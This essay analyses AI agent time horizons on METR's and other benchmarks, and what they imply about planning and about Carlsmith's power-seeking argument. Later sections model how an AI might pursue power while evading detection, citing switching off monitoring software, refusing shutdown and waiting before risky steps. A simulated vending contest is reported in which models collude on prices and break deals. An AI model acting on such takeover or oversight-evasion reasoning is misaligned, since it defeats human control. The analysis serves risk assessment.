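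Persistence also helps agents complete long tasks. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 perfectly completed 44.5 percent of 200 hard tasks with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5 percent with a limit of 200, so many of its failures under the lower limit came from running out of steps. Some runs still failed with the higher limit. Asked to plan a birthday weekend in New York, the model spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates for every weekend in May, never opened the pages for individual events, and used all 200 steps without writing the plan. A person who looked ahead would have saved some steps for writing it.

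How much planning a task requires depends partly on how fast the work can be done. People plan a large program carefully because a bad structure can waste weeks of their work. An agent that can rebuild the program gotree in 14 hours loses hours at most, and starting over may be faster for it than planning ahead. A task can therefore require much less planning from an agent than from a person, so the time a task takes people is weaker evidence of an agent's planning ability.

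A defender of the link between task length and planning can reply that trial and error is often planning. Someone who tries a fix because they have a theory of the fault and expect the fix to work has compared options using a model of the world, and Carlsmith's definition doesn't require long plans. This reply seems right. Agents that do the equivalent of several human hours of debugging on a complicated system very probably do agentic planning in Carlsmith's sense, by making a series of short plans.

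The later premises of the power-seeking argument require longer-range planning. Trial and error works badly for gaining power because a failed attempt may alert people who could prevent another. Software tests mostly let agents retry without penalty, so success on them is weak evidence about how agents would perform when one failure could rule out further attempts.

### Horizons without written reasoning

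Models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act. *Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, measured time horizons for models that had to answer without it. GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, with an interval from under one minute to about an hour. The paper extended the trend since 2019, and its median forecast was that such horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

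GPT-6 Astra passed seven minutes about three months later. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The model was told to give its final answer immediately, without planning or checking, and it used no hidden reasoning.

The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so it failed too few tasks. Fitting the short-answer benchmarks directly gives 2.5 hours. To get a more plausible figure, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail all of them, which lowers the estimate to about 19 minutes. The result depends on that assumption, though the UK government's AI Security Institute separately estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

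So a task that takes a person 20 minutes can take Astra a single action, with no written plan. Any planning would have to happen inside the model, and some may well happen there. Between GPT-5.5 and Astra, the score on chess puzzles rose from 34 to 78 percent, and the score on the Tower of London, a puzzle psychologists use to test how well people plan a sequence of moves, rose from 37 to 70 percent.

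Astra's results on individual benchmarks also show that tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Its usable 50% horizons range from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours, a factor of about 600, even though the model answered in the same way on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Astra's 50% horizon without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| KenKen number puzzles | 15 seconds |
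| Tower of London | 17 seconds |
| Chess puzzles | 1.2 minutes |
| Sudoku | 1.5 minutes |
| Competition mathematics | 24 minutes |
| Spotting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions | 2.6 hours |

The short horizons are mostly on puzzles where a person must work out the consequences of several possible moves. The longest is on a task where a person presumably spends most of the time reading. One would expect this if a minute of human reading is much easier for the model than a minute of human lookahead. Crosswords are an exception, since they need little lookahead but Astra's horizon on them is only 28 seconds.

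With written reasoning and tools, the best agents in November 2026 had a horizon of about 40 hours, 60 to 160 times Astra's estimated 15 to 40 minutes. The ratio is very rough because the tasks are so different, but it suggests that most of the horizon comes from writing things down and trying things out, which lets agents form plans, notice mistakes and change course.

### Longer tasks with equally hard steps

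Researchers can also separate planning from length by supplying the plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The model had all the knowledge it needed and exact instructions, and every step was about as hard as the one before.

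Models still failed as the task got longer. Apart from the two smallest, the models were nearly perfect on the first step, but without written reasoning even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of a fully correct record within 15 turns. Simple arithmetic explains much of the effect. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and can't correct mistakes, then the number of steps at which its chance of overall success falls to s is

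H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99 percent accurate per step has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5 percent accuracy, the task can be 138 steps long, and at 99.9 percent, 693. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, with no change in the ability to plan. Sinha and colleagues point out that small and shrinking gains in accuracy per step could therefore produce the exponential growth on METR's chart.

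Real models did worse than the formula predicted because their accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the record of earlier answers with an artificial one that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the more mistakes even very large models made on later steps. Prompting models to write out their reasoning did not fix this, but Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have the problem. In a separate test that gave all the words at once, GPT-5 could process 2,176 words with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

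At about ten seconds per word, 2,176 words would take a person around six hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon on METR's TH1 was 25 minutes. So when GPT-5 was given the plan, it could do about six hours of human work as reliably as it could complete a 25-minute METR task. The comparison is crude, partly because several people could split up a sum but not a METR task. But the gap is large enough to show that METR's tasks require much more than accurate execution. The agent also has to find out what to do. This can mean planning, but it can also mean knowing the right tool or working out what a vague error message means.

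Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot*, tested a version of the treasure hunt in which an agent had to follow a hidden chain. The agent could learn the next link only by inspecting the current one, so it couldn't plan the route. Seven of the nine models always succeeded when the chain had two links. With 16 links, GPT-4o mini succeeded 7 percent of the time and DeepSeek-V3, the largest open model in the test, succeeded 27 percent of the time. The individual figures are noisy, since one small model did better with 16 links than with four. All nine models are also well behind those of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra, without written reasoning, answered every question correctly on a benchmark that involves following up to ten links.

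In three other tasks, Mittal varied how much of the earlier conversation a model could see. When the model saw less of it, success fell faster as the task grew. Mittal concludes that the failures come from the number of dependent steps, not the amount of text the model has to read. Mittal's hidden-chain task has many dependent steps but requires no lookahead, and success still collapses as the task gets longer. A falling success curve like the ones METR fits therefore does not prove that longer tasks require more planning.

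To find out how much difficulty length adds, Peng and colleagues propose comparing an agent's success rate on a whole task with the rate predicted from its success on the separate stages. Suppose an agent makes each of four repairs 80 percent of the time. If nothing else goes wrong, it should make all four 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41 percent of the time. If it makes all four only 10 percent of the time, it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. The horizon residual is the logarithm of the predicted rate divided by the actual rate, here ln(0.41 / 0.10) ≈ 1.41. A residual near zero would mean that the long task is just many short ones in a row, and a large one would mean that something about the whole task is difficult, such as keeping earlier changes consistent with later ones.

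The residual could come from a loss of focus as easily as from poor planning, but it would still be a better guide than human time alone. It can't be calculated from a time horizon, because METR scores only whether each run succeeds as a whole.

### A simulated year of running a business

Some tests run far longer than any of METR's tasks. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes one from the AI safety company Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The score is the average of five runs.

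The decisions are simple, and the agent only has to plan about as far ahead as a delivery takes, so that the machine doesn't run empty. The hard part is doing this hundreds of times without losing track. According to Wang, Wen and colleagues, every model in the original Vending-Bench had runs that went off course because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops, and some runs exceeded 20 million tokens. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls what these runs lost coherence, which means that an agent's actions stay consistent with one developing picture of its goal and plan. An agent can stay coherent for a year without planning more than a week ahead.

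In a competitive version from August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under false names. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Andon Labs has calculated that a good strategy would earn roughly $63,000 in a year in the version without rivals. Competition lowers profits, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap that wide suggests that agents are now better at keeping a business going than at working out how to run it well.

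During the competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that the machines agree on a minimum price, and soon afterward it sold below that price. An agent that had planned to keep its rivals' prices high while undercutting them would have acted this way, but so would one that made a reasonable proposal and forgot it a few simulated days later.

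## What a 50 percent success rate says about carrying out plans

Nearly every horizon discussed so far is the task length at which an agent fails half the time. How much this weakens the horizon as evidence that an agent can carry out plans depends on which attempts fail and whether the agent could have tried again.

### Why METR stops at 80 percent

METR uses 50 percent as its main success level because it can estimate that level most reliably. Successes and failures are both common around an agent's 50 percent horizon, so a few odd results don't change the estimate much. METR also reads an 80 percent horizon off the same success curve. It doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because, it explains, that would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and harder to time people on.

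Measuring a rare failure rate takes many runs. An agent with a true success rate of 99 percent would complete 100 runs without a failure 37 percent of the time, fail once 37 percent of the time, and fail at least twice 26 percent of the time. A hundred runs therefore can't reliably distinguish it from an agent with a 98 percent success rate. Faulty tasks also matter more when success rates are this high. If one scoring program in a hundred rejects correct work, a perfect agent will seem to be 99 percent reliable.

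GPT-5's success curve on TH1 implies a 99% horizon of about 28 seconds, compared with 137 minutes at 50%. Very little data supports the 28-second estimate, because TH1 has few tasks that take people between 30 seconds and four minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* warns that the suite is too small to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the ones it reports, because up to early 2025 the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days.

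### The 80% horizons

In the same data, models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The gap has since widened.

| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5 | TH1 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 5.3 hours | 42 minutes | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | 12 hours | a little over 1 hour | about 11 |

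In the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80% horizon a little more than fourfold. The comparison is rough because the task suite changed in between. But the two horizons no longer seem to grow at the same rate, which weakens METR's reason for expecting a 99% horizon to follow the same trend.

The 50% and 80% horizons can also rank models differently. Before GPT-5 came out, Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at one hour and 50 minutes, but according to tdo, o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the longest 80% horizon, at 20 minutes. When METR first measured Opus 4.5, on TH1, its 50% horizon was a record, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 32 minutes. METR attributed this to a flatter success curve, since Opus 4.5 did especially well on the longer tasks.

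Some of the flattening comes from the fit's sensitivity to failures on very easy tasks. When Barry counted Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, while its 50% horizon fell to nine hours. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon dropped from about 11 to about 4, the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Barry's other alternatives in that note for METR raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100 percent. Errors in the human times also lower the 80% horizon, because when a hard task's listed time is too short, models may fail where the curve predicts success. Barry's best guess is that correcting these errors would raise the horizon by about 20 percent, with a possible range of 0 to 50 percent. Leaving out the public tasks, however, lowers many recent models' 80% horizons.

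Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was therefore probably about one to two hours. If the 50% horizon is still 4 to 11 times as long as the 80% horizon, the 40-hour horizon that The Information reported in November 2026 corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly 4 to 10 hours.

### Whether the 80% figures are ten times too long

Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) argues that METR's 80% horizons overstate what models can do by roughly a factor of ten. The argument depends on Moss's distinction between typical and marginal horizons. A typical horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length, while a marginal horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time on a randomly chosen task of that length.

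An example shows why the two definitions differ at 80 percent but agree at the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance, or odds of 4 to 1, on an average task of some length. A third of the tasks of that length are average, a third have odds ten times better, and a third have odds ten times worse. The agent's success rates on the three groups are 80, 98 and 29 percent, which average only 69 percent. The average falls below 80 because an easier task can raise the success rate by at most 20 points, while a harder one can lower it by nearly 80. If the agent instead has even odds on an average task, the three rates are 50, 91 and 9 percent, which average 50 percent.

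Moss fitted a model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and found that they differ a lot. METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss's typical 80% horizon for the same model was about 21 minutes, and the marginal one was less than a minute. For the strongest models at the time, the marginal horizon was about six minutes. Moss thought six minutes seemed rather short, but found it believable because models seldom get the details of a request exactly right on the first try.

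Kwa replied that METR's figure isn't a typical horizon. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, including tasks that are unusually hard for their length, and never calculates an average difficulty, so variation in difficulty already flattens the curve. Moss conceded this, but doubted that METR's figure is a marginal horizon either.

Barry's separate model, which computes marginal horizons, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspects that Moss's were so short because Moss included the tasks whose human times METR had only guessed. A wrong guess can make a task look unusually hard for its length, so these errors make difficulty seem to vary more than it does.

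Moss is right that the marginal horizon is the useful one for someone giving an agent a new task. The replies refute the claim that METR's figures are ten times too long. But of two careful analyses of nearly the same data, one puts the 80% horizon at about a tenth of METR's figure and the other at twice METR's figure. Moss thinks any current estimate depends mostly on the assumptions behind it.

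### What an average of 50 percent hides

A 50 percent success rate can mean that an agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always completes half of them and never completes the rest. GPT-5 was in between, since it always completed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, the chance that five runs of one task all succeed is 1/3 from the tasks it always solves plus 1/3 × (1/2)^5, or about 0.01, from the mixed ones, for a total of about 0.34. If it had a 50 percent chance of success on every task, the chance would be (1/2)^5, or about 0.03.

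| | GPT-5's split | Every task a coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two runs both succeed | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Five runs all succeed | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| At least one of two runs succeeds | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| At least one of five runs succeeds | 0.66 | 0.97 |

GPT-5 is therefore much more consistent than one would expect from its 50 percent success rate, and retrying helps it much less. Twenty runs would raise the chance of at least one success to 0.67, barely more than five runs would. After one success on a task, the chance that GPT-5 succeeds on the next run is 0.42/0.50, or about 83 percent, compared with only about 17 percent after one failure.

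The pattern extends beyond GPT-5, since Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 percent of all sets of runs in METR's data were unanimous. But "always" here means in every run METR made, which was about eight per task on TH1. If GPT-5 completes a task 90 percent of the time, it has a 43 percent chance of passing all eight runs, so it would probably fail some of the tasks in the always-solved third if it were run more times.

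METR also starts each run from scratch, with no record of what went wrong before. An agent that could see why its last attempt failed might do better than these numbers imply, but it would still need a way to tell that the attempt had failed. METR uses scoring programs to determine this, and the agent often doesn't know the result.

### The half-life model

The success curve also raises the question of why agents fail more often at longer tasks, since an agent that can do a day's work ought to be able to do it twice and finish two days' work. Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes an answer from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The central quantity in survival analysis is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of time given no failure so far.

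The simplest possibility is a hazard rate that never changes, as with a radioactive atom, which is no likelier to decay in its thousandth year than in its first. An agent's chance of completing a task of human time t would then be

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon, which now acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

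Ord found that this curve fits METR's early data about as well as the logistic curve, though it has one adjustable number instead of two. If it is right, a long task is a chain of smaller ones, failure at any of them makes the whole task fail, and agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes. Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, and the 99% horizon a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, agents would reach a given task length at 99% about four years after they reached it at 50%, and each additional nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) would take another two years.

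METR's baseliners didn't follow this pattern. They succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them about a 6 percent chance at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20 percent. People may be better than AI agents at repairing earlier mistakes. Ord also offers a more mundane explanation, that the baseliners differ in ability. The strongest people would account for most of the successes on the longest tasks, so the group would seem to become more reliable with length even if no individual did.

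Later AI models didn't follow the half-life model either. With a constant hazard rate, Opus 4.6 would have had an 80% horizon of almost four hours instead of a little over one.

### Declining hazards

Other analyses in 2026 fitted a Weibull curve, p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ). When κ is 1, this is the half-life model, and when κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. One analysis estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that agents probably don't have a half-life.

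The table compares the two curves for an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Declining hazard (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 93% | 84% |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 100-hour task | 0.1% | 6% |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

With a declining hazard, the agent does worse than a half-life would predict on tasks shorter than its horizon and better on longer ones. One possible explanation is that an agent that has got through the first few hours understands the task and is less likely to go wrong after that. This would matter for the argument about planning, because such an agent would become more dependable the further it got into a plan.

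### What horizon curves can't show

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve doesn't support that reading. A curve like METR's compares different tasks, which differ in difficulty as well as length. Ord raised this problem in a footnote in 2025.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of two hours on half of all tasks and 20 hours on the other half, with a constant hazard on every task. As task length increases from zero to two hours, average success falls from 100 percent to 72 percent, a loss of 28 percent. From 20 hours to 22, it falls from 25.0 percent to 23.3 percent, a relative loss of only 7 percent. The hazard seems to drop to a quarter of its initial value only because the agent fails nearly all the harder tasks at 20 hours and beyond, so the remaining successes come from the easier ones.

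Zhao shows that this holds beyond special cases. If a success curve of METR's type has a steepness b of 1 or less, some mixture of constant hazards reproduces it exactly. Hazards that rise during each task can produce the same curve, and so can hazards that fall slowly enough. More data of the same kind couldn't distinguish these possibilities, because they all predict the same curve.

In Zhao's model, a curve steeper than 1 rules out constant and falling hazards. A curve is steeper than 1 when its 80% horizon is more than a quarter of its 50% horizon. The ratio is below a quarter for most of the recent models in METR's published figures, but Zhao's own fits to TH1 put it slightly above a quarter for GPT-5 and o3.

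Running each task several times can show whether the hazard rises or falls as a task goes on, which the curve alone cannot. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task expose the agent to the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the chance of succeeding twice at one hour equals the chance of succeeding once at two. If the hazard rises, two one-hour runs are safer than one two-hour run because the agent never reaches the riskier second hour. The chance of two successes at one hour then matches the chance of a single success at some length shorter than two hours. If the hazard falls, the matching length is longer than two hours. To tell which case holds, one can compare the task lengths at which the one-run and two-run curves reach the same success rate.

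Zhao applied this to METR's public records of individual runs. No model's 95 percent interval lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the TH1 data, the interval lay entirely on the side of a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. Runs that METR launched together might agree because of a shared glitch, which would look like a rising hazard. The evidence is weaker on TH1.1, where only three of the five models that could be tested this way gave the same result. When only tasks that METR had timed people on were included, none of the ten strongest models gave that result.

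In work that Zhao summarizes, Merlet Echavarría compared the task length at which an agent has a 50 percent chance of succeeding once with the length at which it has a 50 percent chance of succeeding four times in a row. If the risk of failure per unit of task length were constant, the second length would be a quarter of the first. On average, it was a little less than half.

These results depend on assumptions that METR's data can't check. The most important is that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. If long tasks are a different kind of task, and their difficulty for agents grows faster than the time people need to do them, the numbers would look the same even if no agent became less reliable as it worked. Zhao proposes testing the same task at several lengths.

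More direct experiments fit a rising hazard, in which an error becomes more likely as a run goes on. When Sinha and colleagues put errors into the record of a model's earlier answers, the model made more mistakes afterward. The failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues traced seem to suggest the opposite, since the median first error came only 18 percent of the way in. But a run can continue long after it has gone wrong, as when one agent spent 81 turns waiting for a reply, and the extra turns make the first error look earlier as a share of the run.

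There is some evidence that agents become less reliable as they get further into a task, and so far no good evidence that they become more reliable.

### Which success rate the power-seeking argument needs

Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning doesn't require a particular success rate, so an agent that often fails can still meet it. METR's human baseliners succeeded in only about half of their attempts on the longer tasks, though they were clearly planning. A 50% horizon is enough for the first premise of the power-seeking argument, which requires only that planners exist, as long as the successes came from planning.

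A success rate doesn't separate failures where an agent dropped its plan from failures where it didn't know enough to finish. Carlsmith's later requirement of adequate execution coherence is that other priorities don't make the system drop its plan. This sounds more like a demand for reliability, but only the first kind of failure counts against it.

The rate matters much more for premises four and five, which concern plans to gain or keep power. How high it has to be depends on what happens after a failure. A simple model makes this explicit. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt is final, because someone notices and steps in or because the opportunity is gone. If the attempts are independent and the agent keeps going until it succeeds or has to stop, its chance of eventual success is

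s / (s + (1 − s)d)

| Success per attempt | No failure is final | 1 failure in 10 is final | Half of failures are final | Every failure is final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 1% | 100% | 9% | 2% | 1% |

Some steps toward power belong near the left of this table. An agent that looks for a security flaw in its own copy of a program can fail thousands of times without anyone knowing. For plans like this, a 50% horizon understates what an agent can do, and even a 10% horizon might be relevant. Switching off the software that monitors the agent, or openly refusing to be shut down, belongs near the right.

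GPT-5 fails a third of tasks near its horizon however often it tries, so unlimited retries would raise its chance of success on such a task to only 67 percent. Running a thousand copies of one model has the same limit, because the copies aren't independent and will tend to fail at the same things. They will also tend to succeed at the same things, so a plan that works for one copy will probably work for many. An agent stuck on one plan can also switch to another, which METR's repeated runs don't measure.

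A plan to disempower humanity would probably include several steps at which a failure is final. If there are ten such steps, an agent needs a 93 percent chance of success at each to have an even chance overall, and a 99 percent chance at each to have a 90 percent chance overall. METR can't measure success rates this high, and estimates from its fitted curves depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. For Opus 4.6, the logistic curve gives a 99 percent horizon of roughly 15 seconds, while assuming a half-life of 12 hours gives about ten minutes.

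Both figures are far below 12 hours. But if horizons at every success rate double every 3.6 months, the half-life model implies that agents will reach a given length at 99 percent a little under two years after they reach it at 50 percent, and the logistic model implies about three and a half years. The delay will be longer if the gap between the 50 and 99 percent horizons keeps widening, as it seemed to do between 2025 and 2026.

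Low reliability could also affect whether an agent tries at all. If an agent knew it had a 50 percent chance at a step where failure is final, it might well wait, and people would then see few failed attempts before a successful one. An agent that overrated its chances would try too early, and its failure would alert people.

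## Software tasks compared with other kinds of work

Nearly all the horizons and success rates discussed so far come from software and closely related fields. METR warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do any intellectual task that takes a person two hours. METR's founding paper was first titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and is now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

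Epoch AI cites an estimate that people could do roughly 35 percent of the tasks in the US economy remotely, and software accounts for only some of those. If agents' ability to complete long software tasks is specific to software, a time horizon of one working week on those tasks is little evidence that they could plan a business or a political campaign.

### Why agents improve fastest at software

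AI developers can train models on a great deal of public code, and software suits reinforcement learning because a program can check the results. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

METR's tests rely on the same kind of checking. Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, pointed out that any task a program can grade can also serve as a training exercise. To avoid overstating what models can do in the real world, METR would have to make its gradable tasks more realistic than the exercises AI companies train on, and Kwa considers this hard. METR also mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, so it may leave out work on which models are making little progress.

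Models may have long software horizons because training made them better planners in general, with the results showing up first in software. Or training may have taught them habits that work only in software, such as running the tests after every change and fixing whatever fails. If models became better planners in general, horizons should also be growing in fields where developers train them less.

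### Horizons from nine existing benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks covering science questions, mathematics, programming, computer use, driving and other areas. It combined published scores with estimates of how long the tasks take people, and METR ran almost no new tests.

Where a benchmark had scores for individual tasks or difficulty levels, METR fitted a success curve much as usual. Many benchmarks have only one overall published score per model, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the steepness of the curve. For these, METR assumed the average steepness from its own suite, where each doubling of the time a task takes humans cuts the odds of success by about 45 percent, and found the horizon that would produce the published score. When tested on METR's own suite, this shortcut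 gave horizons within a factor of two of those from the full method, and usually within 25 percent.

The human times were rough. For one mathematics benchmark, Kwa timed himself on 28 problems and solved 24. For programming puzzles, he used 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard ones, which is about how long they had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. For driving, METR took the distance Tesla's self-driving software covered before a person had to take over and converted it to time, assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways.

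| Field | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | not comparable | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | not meaningful | not meaningful |

METR's software horizon, then about 100 minutes and doubling roughly every four months, was typical of intellectual work that a program can grade. The horizon for computer use was about fifty times shorter, but that gap is only about 5.6 doublings, or roughly two years at four months each. Growth wasn't clearly slower than exponential in any of the fields. But METR had very few fields with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether such fields generally catch up.

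A short horizon in some field doesn't show that an agent plans badly there, because horizons also partly measure perception and dexterity. OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary desktop computer tasks, examined 550 failed attempts and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75 percent of them. It judged that the agents planned well and executed poorly. Clicking may not explain everything, since METR found horizons just as short on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying code. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, and poor planning is clearly not the main reason.

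METR also found that length didn't predict difficulty for some kinds of task. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4 percent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its 50% horizon would be more than 1,000 minutes of video. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than a question about a short one. To check whether irrelevant footage explained the result, it ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which marks the relevant parts of each video. The length of those parts made almost no difference to accuracy either.

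METR considered a model's time horizon meaningless if the model's odds of failure rose too little with the time a task takes humans. It therefore left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half the models, doubling that time raised the odds of failure by less than 28 percent.

### Cybersecurity

Hacking is one of the few fields outside general software with a dedicated task suite. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports time horizons at an 80 percent success rate on tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time.

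Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizons had doubled every 4.2 months over a similar period.

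Two models then exceeded what the suite could measure, since its longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt, and the sixth as well when AISI removed the token limit. At the earlier doubling time, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would have taken nearly two years, but these results came only about eight months after Sonnet 4.5. The size of the jump is uncertain because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking when it was released, and six tasks are very few.

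AISI's two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, are better evidence about planning. An agent starts with a foothold in the network and has to carry out a long attack. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step range, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts. If the steps were independent and no mistake could be undone, the model would need a success rate above 98 percent on each step to finish that often. It is more likely that the model often recovered from mistakes. The same version finished the other range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

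These attacks require many dependent steps, and the hacking agents did more than follow set instructions. But nobody defends the networks, so a failed step doesn't alert anyone who could shut the attacker out.

### Ordinary occupational work

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, took tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of what people do in their jobs. They used GPT-4 to keep only tasks where a language model could save at least 10 percent of the time. From these they collected about 12,000 examples of more than 6,600 tasks, most of which take a person between one and ten hours. Each example went to five of 41 models. People with experience of the work then rated the answers from 1 to 9 based on how a manager would see them. A rating of 7 or more meant the manager could use the answer without edits.

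Across all models, 60 percent of answers reached that level, and 27 percent were better than an average worker's. Task length mattered surprisingly little. When tasks were ten times as long, a 60 percent success rate fell by only about seven percentage points. With the slope the researchers estimated from METR's data, it would fall to about 34 percent. They use "crashing waves" for progress in which models go quickly from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. They found a "rising tide" instead, in which success improves on short and long tasks together.

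| Type of job | Usable without edits | Average task length | Fall in odds of success for a task ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 63% | 5 hours | 16% |
| Community and social service | 62% | 11 hours | 21% |
| Management | 56% | 17 hours | 24% |
| Computing and mathematics | 56% | 20 hours | 25% |
| Legal | 50% | 10 hours | none detectable |

Computing doesn't stand out in these results. Models did about as well at management, and somewhat better at sales.

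Mertens and colleagues also report that the length of task models can complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which seems faster than METR's trend. But success falls by only about two percentage points each time task length doubles, so a small improvement in success doubles the horizon. The researchers note this and prefer to track success rates. The best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If progress continues at that pace, which they treat as an upper bound, models will succeed at 88 to 97 percent of these tasks by 2030.

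In fact, a horizon means very little here. The fitted curve for all models together is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(t)

where p is the success rate and t is the human time in minutes. Setting p to 0.5 gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours, and setting it to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of about three seconds. By METR's own rule, the data wouldn't qualify for a horizon at all, since doubling the task length raises the odds of failure by only about 8 percent.

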